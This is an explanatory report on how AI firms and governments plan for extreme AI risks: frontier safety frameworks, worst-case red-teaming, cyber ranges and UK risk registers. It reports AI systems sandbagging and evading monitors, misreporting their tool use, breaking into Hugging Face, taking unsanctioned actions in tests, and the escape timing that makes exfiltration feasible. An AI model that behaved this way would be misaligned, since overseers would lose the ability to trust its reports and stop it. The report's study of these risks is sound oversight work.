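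Finally, the safety case can include conditions under which it expires, such as a new version of the model, a newly discovered method of attack or a fall in the cost of using the model. Suppose the company allowed 200 attempts at each exercise because that was all a particular attacker could afford, and the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price falls by 90%, he can afford 2,000 attempts and his chance rises to 86%, even though neither he nor the model has become more skilled.

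That condition works only if someone notices the fall in price, and nobody can write a condition for an event they haven't imagined. A fixed end date, perhaps six months after approval, avoids both problems because the case lapses even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. The company then has to make its argument again, preferably with a different person writing the dissent.

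## What do AI companies' safety frameworks do with extreme scenarios?

An AI company uses its frontier safety framework to decide when a model needs a safety case or other protection, and what to do if that protection isn't ready. Most of the rules are "if-then" rules that require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then tighten its security, and may not release the model until it has safeguards against misuse. Employees can agree to this rule whether they expect such a model by spring or in 2040, and the company loses very little if the model never arrives.

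An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient.

The rules in these frameworks contain no dates, but they still depend on forecasts. Companies have to decide which disasters to write rules for and when to test whether a model has reached a threshold. They also have to decide whether to act when they expect a model to develop a dangerous ability or wait until it has.

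### Which disasters get a rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk it poses meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, which OpenAI defines as having an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This definition sets no minimum probability, so a disaster that forecasters give one chance in a million could meet it. The risk must also be measurable, and it must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be something nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

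These other criteria exclude more than plausibility does. Barak's "hot mess" of many smaller failures would probably not qualify, because no single failure in it is severe enough. The model that copies itself to rented computers has no threshold either. OpenAI thought its analysis of how such a model would cause harm was too immature, so it made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research topic and suggested formally tracking the ability if a model gained it. The model would trigger safeguards only if it also crossed an existing threshold, for example by being very good at hacking.

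A company can apply an if-then rule only if it can tell whether the condition has been met, so it makes sense for the company to want something it can measure. But the lack of a test for a disaster doesn't make the disaster less likely.

### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That includes a cyberattack that killed 300 people and did $4 billion of damage, which would be far too small for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, and with the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

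The EU Code names four risks that signatories must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each one, a company has to write scenarios describing how the harm could happen and define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The company is also asked to forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and it can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. OpenAI's public document gives no such date.

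As a result, OpenAI now has three tiers for loss of control, which had no threshold of its own in 2025. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can acquire resources while people are trying to stop it, which is similar to the rented-computer scenario. However, OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it has no developed tiers for manipulation.

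SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks.

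Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise less. The strictest rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires halting development of a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI designates only a separate document, its legal framework, to comply with SB 53. That document says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it contains no equivalent rule for halting development, so California probably couldn't enforce the halt rule.

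Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives companies a scenario as specific as the one American banks receive each year. The Code requires OpenAI to consider loss of control, but OpenAI decides what to assume about how capable the escaped model is, how many safeguards have already failed and how long staff take to notice.

### When to test

A company that tests its models at fixed intervals, rather than when it expects a test to find something, doesn't need a forecast to know when a test is due. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase. If effective computing power grew 64-fold, OpenAI would have run at least six tests and Google DeepMind two.

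OpenAI's 2025 framework instead ties testing to deployment. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, and OpenAI tests a model earlier in development if "justified by our forecasts and threat models". Staff don't have to test models that are obviously too weak, but if they underestimate a model, they may not test it and so may not discover the mistake.

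In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that nobody was monitoring broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI now monitors every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and any evaluation that involves tools, so staff no longer have to predict which of these models will be dangerous. OpenAI says the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires.

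Google DeepMind deals with the timing problem by building in a margin. The September 2025 version of its framework uses "early warning" tests with an alert level meant to be low enough that a model triggers it before reaching a dangerous capability. The size of the margin depends on how much models will improve before the next test, so setting it also requires a forecast.

### Acting before the threshold

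A company that waits until a model reaches a threshold may not have time to build the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, or about 16 points a month. If scores kept rising at that rate, a company that set its threshold at 90% and needed three months to build safeguards would have to start when its best model scored about 41% and still looked fairly harmless.

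In the same December 2025 post, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity, without predicting that each one would. It treated the scenario as a stress test would, although it chose the scenario because it expected scores to keep rising. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, so preparations that began in December were only about two months early.

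OpenAI has also changed how much evidence it needs to treat a model as over a threshold. In some cases, it has done so because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Suppose extra precautions cost $40 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected damage if the model is over the threshold. The precautions are worth their cost if the chance of that is above 2%. If the tests leave a 10% chance, the company should pay for the precautions even though the model is probably under the threshold.

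This practice is cautious only if the tests are hard enough. Once a model gets full marks on a test, the test can't show how much more the model can do.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In November 2026, it said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore say it had met the threshold without saying whether it accepted METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed.

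A threshold based on expected progress leaves more time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check it, and a company that dislikes the consequences can avoid them by forecasting slower progress. Using both expected and observed progress, as Anthropic does, is best because an observed speed-up still meets the threshold if the company's forecasts were too low.

Anthropic has relaxed the rules for what it must do when it meets a threshold. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if it lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, drops that general promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. This may be true, but one of the most important "then" clauses now depends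 on what competitors do.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must publicly acknowledge doing so, stay more protective than the other company and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A bank supervisor, by contrast, would not lower one bank's pass mark because another bank was weaker.

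### The first Critical model

Under OpenAI's rules, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule this out for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

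On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

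The threshold worked, in that OpenAI had written down in 2025 what a Critical model could do, recognised one when it appeared and accepted real delays. But the 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be good enough, and only required development to halt until the company had specified them. OpenAI therefore chose the safeguards after it knew what the model could do, while preparing to sell it.

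Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule is debatable, because some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the stricter controls. OpenAI could say that it confirmed the Critical level only in September, when the safeguards were already in place. A critic could reply that the framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will reach Critical. If OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule this out, the rule applied from 7 August. OpenAI could still answer that the stricter controls were the safeguards the rule required, and the rule contains no standard for checking whether they were.

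The published results are also hard to judge without a stated pass mark. In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for a minimum standard for each, but it gives no figure for refusals, so an outsider can't tell whether 85% would have been accepted too.

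### Since the August announcement

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect the abilities of future models. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It appears not to have published a revised version by early December, but it has published parts of what one might contain, including the September guidelines on safety cases.

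*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, which includes testable claims. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

Giving the order may take much longer. Under rules it described in August, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection, even if both targets are met.

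A tester could compare that hour with the time a model needs to escape. Suppose the model's files take up one terabyte and the automatic stop has failed. If the company limits outgoing data to one gigabit a second, copying the files takes more than two hours, so staff have time to stop it. At ten gigabits a second, copying takes 13 minutes and finishes before the alert is due. Between those two speeds is a cliff edge like those nuclear operators had to find.

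### Rehearsing the day after

AI companies also run tabletop exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The event they consider most likely is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with AI agents escaping a test environment or with a criminal using a model already on sale.

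An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios to help it prepare, and that these "are not treated as inevitable." Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement describes well how to use a scenario. However, many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, and many top researchers and executives consider one inevitable, so for them the exercise is also a forecast.

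The planning includes red-teaming for worst cases, but it focuses on the political response to a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and they are mainly trying to educate members of Congress beforehand. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

This preparation has some public value, since a Congress that understands AI is less likely to pass a bad law in a panic. But it tests whether the company would survive the catastrophe politically, not whether it could limit the damage. If a cyberattack shut down a city's water supply, the utility would want the AI company to identify the account responsible, stop the agents and tell engineers which systems they had entered. OpenAI has a response plan for investigating and containing incidents, and an exercise could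 test the plan on those tasks. The companies may well run such exercises too, but they haven't published results that would let anyone judge them.

### Which practices bind

The table checks the main practices against the three conditions that make a bank or plant operator likely to act on a bad result.

| Practice | Outsider sets the scenario | Pass mark fixed in advance | Failure has consequences |
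|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | No | Yes, in words that leave room for judgement | Yes: more safeguards and possible delay |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Astra | No | Not in the published framework | Yes: no release |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress | No | Yes, but the company's own expectations can trigger it | Fewer since version 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind's early warning tests | No | Yes, set by the company | Yes: the company must prepare safeguards |
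| EU Code | Partly: it names four risks | Set by the company | Yes, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Partly: it defines catastrophic risk | Set by the company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| "Day after" exercises | No | None reported | None reported |

None of them meets all three conditions. The capability thresholds come closest, and the Astra delays show that they can slow a company down and cost it money. But OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision after hearing from its Safety Advisory Group, which is a panel of senior staff. A board committee oversees those leaders.

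The thresholds also depend on the company keeping the people who apply them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The EU Code is the most promising way to have someone other than the company choose some of the scenarios, because it already requires companies to write scenarios and lets a regulator ask to see them. The regulator could add a few of its own each year, as the Federal Reserve does for banks.

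OpenAI could start sooner by using its outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI agrees the scope of the work with each organisation, and could let one of them choose a scenario without telling the training team. The assessor might suppose that a model has disabled its monitoring at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and that the on-call engineer's phone is dead. OpenAI would have to set a time limit beforehand for stopping the model, and keep the next training run on hold if it missed that limit.

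## What does red-teaming against the worst case show?

A red team can test a model's average case or its worst case before release. Average-case testing measures how the model usually behaves and gives a rate, such as three bad replies in every 100,000. Worst-case testing estimates the most harm someone could plausibly do with the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how a model is likely to behave and what it can do.

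Suppose ten million people use a model and one of them wants to make a biological weapon. A tester who reads the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading that person's. The tester will probably miss them and report that nobody misuses the model this way.

A worst-case tester plays an attacker who is skilled, has money and has removed the model's refusals, because a test that assumed a clumsy amateur would reveal little about the person who could do the most damage. The result doesn't depend on how many such capable attackers exist, so it can't show how likely an attack is.

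The ceiling is an estimate because a red-teamer can report only the worst result she managed to produce, and someone with better methods might produce a worse one.

### The worst case for a model anyone can download

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

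OpenAI's researchers assumed a misuser with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed that this person could not build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone able to do that would have little need for gpt-oss. To simulate the misuser, they used the company's best training methods and removed nearly all of the model's refusals. They did not release the altered versions.

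The researchers first compared these versions with o3, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and had judged below its High threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model got through any of five simulated networks without hints.

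They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download and misuse, such as DeepSeek R1. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of these at biology, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

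The researchers did not train the rival open models for misuse, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But their training data was fairly small and their software tools were simple, so they may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do.

They also warn against judging each open model only by what it adds to existing ones. If every new model may be three points better than the best one already available, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points without any of them looking like a large step.

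### Twelve runs against one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results in December 2026 from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none.

Each model had to gain control of the research section of the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

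GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence of how well it performs on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that. But that rate applies only under the test's conditions, and the test doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attack a real company or how likely such an attack would be to succeed.

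Several conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protections but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

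Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access and no human expert to guide them, and AISI thinks a larger budget could have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that a model can do at least that much, but not how much more it could do.

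AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI got all 12 results in four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Forecasting ordinary misbehaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, an average-case method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model has used. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers can score after release by measuring the real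 rate in the same way.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, a simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

The simulation did less well at predicting the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers found no evidence that the simulation was better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. It helped mainly when a rate changed a lot, and its forecast was the closer of the two in eight of 11 such cases.

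The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering may fix.

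Engineering will help less with rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If people have 500 million conversations with the model each month, the failure will happen about 50 times.

Even a vast sample would miss some failures, because the conversations come from people using an older model. If that model couldn't carry out a cyberattack, few people will have spent long asking it to. The researchers still want developers to stress-test models separately for rare, severe failures.

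### What a pass proves

A model passes a worst-case test if the testers can't get it to do the dangerous thing. This shows that those testers failed with the methods, time and money they had. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on Zero Energy, but according to Thesis9, AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The choice of test matters too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but only 86 of the 226 challenges in a set based on real systems. Either result alone would give a poor idea of what the model can do.

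A pass is also less reassuring for an open-weight model, because people who want to misuse it can keep working on the same files as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. OpenAI can retest Astra when attackers improve and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't withdraw copies of gpt-oss from other people's computers.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it always considers the question unprompted. In tests for scheming, its written reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation 27% of the time.

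Testers may also fail to notice sandbagging. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it when the model underperformed on AI safety research tasks.

This gives testers much more reason to doubt a pass than a failure, because a model can hide an ability by doing badly on purpose but can't fake breaking into a network. AISI's result would be valid even if both Astra models had known throughout that Zero Energy was a simulation.

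### Are the assumptions too harsh?

Critics of worst-case tests complain that having a model without safeguards attack an undefended network reveals little about the real world. Williams and colleagues make a milder version of this complaint, calling the prompts in traditional tests "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs."

The record of real attacks partly supports the critics. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies warned that advanced AI could transform hacking within months. By September, companies were issuing security fixes at a record rate, but attacks had not risen to match, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November, but none of the weaknesses exploited were new,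 according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

So anyone who treats a worst-case result as a forecast of next month's attacks will probably overestimate them. But the centre attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so the attackers' record doesn't show what they would do with an Astra that had no safeguards.

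How harsh an assumption is also depends on the model. Assuming that the safeguards are gone is realistic for gpt-oss, because anyone with modest skill can remove them, but for Astra it means that someone has stolen the model or found a way past all of OpenAI's protections.

The best reply to the critics is that testers can state each assumption and then relax it. The table does this for Zero Energy.

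| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result | How to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary user could do | Test the public version |
| No security staff | Overstates success against a guarded company | Add staff who can respond |
| Extra starting access | Overstates success from outside the network | Test from outside and inside separately |
| No human expert | Understates what a skilled attacker could do | Pair the model with an expert |
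| Small network without cloud systems | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but less to search | Build a larger network |

AISI already plans to test the two starting points separately. The US Department of Energy describes a testing system, Stormbreaker, that lets users vary one component at a time, such as the model's tools or instructions, and measure the difference. Stormbreaker can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, which would find the sort of cliff edge that nuclear operators look for.

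Relaxing one condition at a time can miss how conditions interact. For example, security staff might stop a model that starts outside the network but not one that starts inside. Testing all eight combinations of the first three conditions in the table 12 times each would take 96 runs. At $168 a run, model usage would cost about $16,000, but building the extra versions of the network and paying the security staff would cost far more.

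OpenAI's published refusal rate for Astra can't replace these runs, because a break-in takes many steps and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. The chance of a successful attack therefore depends on who is asking and how much help they need.

Some test conditions are dangerous to make more realistic. AISI used to run some tests with live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI kept Zero Energy offline, which made the test less realistic but meant that the models could attack only a made-up company.

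## How do governments prepare for extreme AI scenarios?

An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. If the model is running somewhere else, or a criminal is using it to shut down a city's water supply, the government has to respond. Officials need to decide beforehand who would act and with what legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues use Britain as their main example because they consider its AI policy by far the most advanced. Even there, officials still plan for AI mostly as a slow-moving problem.

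### How Britain ranks its risks

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment is a classified list of the most serious risks to the country. The government published the latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July.

In the UK, a government department is responsible for each risk and writes a reasonable worst case for it. The 2021 House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* describes this scenario as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. It is "a planning tool and not a prediction". For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telephones for several weeks. Panels of experts then challenge the scenario.

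The department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy. A pandemic of an unknown disease that causes symptoms in up to half the population scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

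The scores don't reflect large differences at the extremes. An event with a 1 in 600 chance and one with a 1 in 60,000 chance both get a 1 for likelihood. The impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster just severe enough to score 5 gets the same score as one a hundred times worse.

Once a risk is on the list, one department becomes responsible for planning for it. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each risk that officials class as catastrophic. Each plan sets out when the Cabinet Office would take over the response and what it would do, according to a UK Government update on the lessons of COVID-19.

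### Why a loss of control is hard to list

The assessment looks only a few years ahead. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, from the assessment's early days, describes a 20-year view, but by the time of the Lords report, officials decided whether to include a risk based only on its likelihood over the next two years.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2023 and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another. After the two reviews, the Cabinet Office extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, because these can change much faster. The two-year limit that Mengesha and colleagues criticise therefore no longer applies to every risk. A model that escapes by itself doesn't fit either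 category well, because no human intended the harm but the threat could change within months.

Officials have also excluded risks that fall below a minimum likelihood. According to a description of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the threshold was a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. The 2026 guide says only that a reasonable worst case leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", so the threshold may have changed.

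That floor is probably not what keeps AI out. Even assuming slow AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That is about 0.08% every two years, or 80 times the floor.

The more important obstacle is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. When the Cabinet Office lengthened the horizon, it also took chronic risks out of the register. The *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them separately.

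In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) answered a written parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. He said that the government keeps all risks under review and that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk. Eight days later, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister in the technology department, wrote, also in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". The July register added several risks, including a cyberattack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy, but none of the additions described in the guide is a loss of control.

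The chronic label suits job losses and a gradual decline in public trust, but not a model that leaves a company's network and has copies in four countries within a day.

The UK government can partly defend its approach. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* recognises that chronic risks can make emergencies more likely and more serious, and departments have to show how AI affects each acute risk they are responsible for. If a criminal used a model to attack a water company, the new entry on water infrastructure would cover it. Officials also prepare for consequences that many disasters share, so an emergency team can deliver bottled water without knowing whether a person or an AI system shut off the pumps. But if an AI system did it, someone also has to find and stop the model, or it may shut off the pumps in another city the next day.

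### Checking whether the response would work

The National Capabilities Assessment is closer to a stress test than the register is. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities against the reasonable worst cases in the government's planning assumptions. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that a dedicated team red-teamed the assessment for the first time, with help from the Government Office for Science.

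The results are internal. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but doesn't say what they are. It is also setting up independent panels to examine the plans for the most severe crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

Because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They argue that the assessment still needs a set of AI scenarios. If nobody asks the assessors to suppose that a model has escaped, they have no reason to check whether an official could order a cloud provider to switch it off.

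The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found another weakness in November. Most of Britain's plans deal with one emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several at once. The cyberattack in AI executives' "day after" planning would cause several of these at once. The committee wants regular stress tests across sectors, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Such a test might show that the water company's emergency plan relies on the mobile network, whose own plan relies on fuel deliveries that drivers can't pay for.

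### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

In capability-based planning, planners start with many scenarios and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. Defence planners have long used this method, and Mengesha and colleagues adapted it for AI in August 2026.

The researchers first chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class, they looked for scenarios that differed on three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, they asked whether only a few actors had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had already begun to improve itself. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had access, and whether the AI acted without human approval. If two scenarios had the same three answers, the researchers kept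 the more severe one. Their library has 28 scenarios, four short of the 32 needed to cover every combination in all four classes.

The older American planning scenarios focused too heavily on terrorism, and they also show why scenarios need to be updated. Officials wrote them in the mid-2000s, and the scenarios continued to shape the country's list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed.

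The researchers defined each of their 65 capabilities as an action and the thing acted on, such as containing a model or containing computing power. Raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates for every scenario:

- Would it help with a need that this scenario creates?
- Could a competent government put it in place in time, without preparing in advance?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing else could replace it?

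They also score its effectiveness and its cost to other people, each from 1 to 3.

If an escaped model were running on a cloud customer's machines, the power to make the provider switch them off would help, so that power passes the first gate. Parliament probably couldn't create it within a few days, so it fails the second, which means the government should prepare it now. The power is also necessary if nobody else could stop the model. A rater might give it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for harm to others, because a hospital could be using the same machines.

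The last step is to apply a decision rule to the ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios where a capability would make a real difference without seriously harming others. A "decisive" rule counts only those where it would change the course of the crisis. Another rule counts existential scenarios where the capability is effective and has no substitute. A minister who changes the rule has to redo the calculation but not the ratings.

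### What the pilot found

Coordination seems to help in almost every AI crisis, but it rarely ends one. Among the 13 capabilities the researchers had time to rate, those for coordination within government and with other countries did best under most rules. Under the decisive rule, though, getting government institutions to act together qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the AI's deployment qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

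Governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities before a crisis. The gaps were worst for loss of control and concentration of power, because existing institutions can already do part of what is needed to respond to an attack with a virus or hacking software.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities to be ready at once. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them were ready would be only 28% (0.9¹²). For a biological attack that required three capabilities, the chance would be 73%. A government could therefore do well on nearly every item in an audit and still be unlikely to stop an escaped model.

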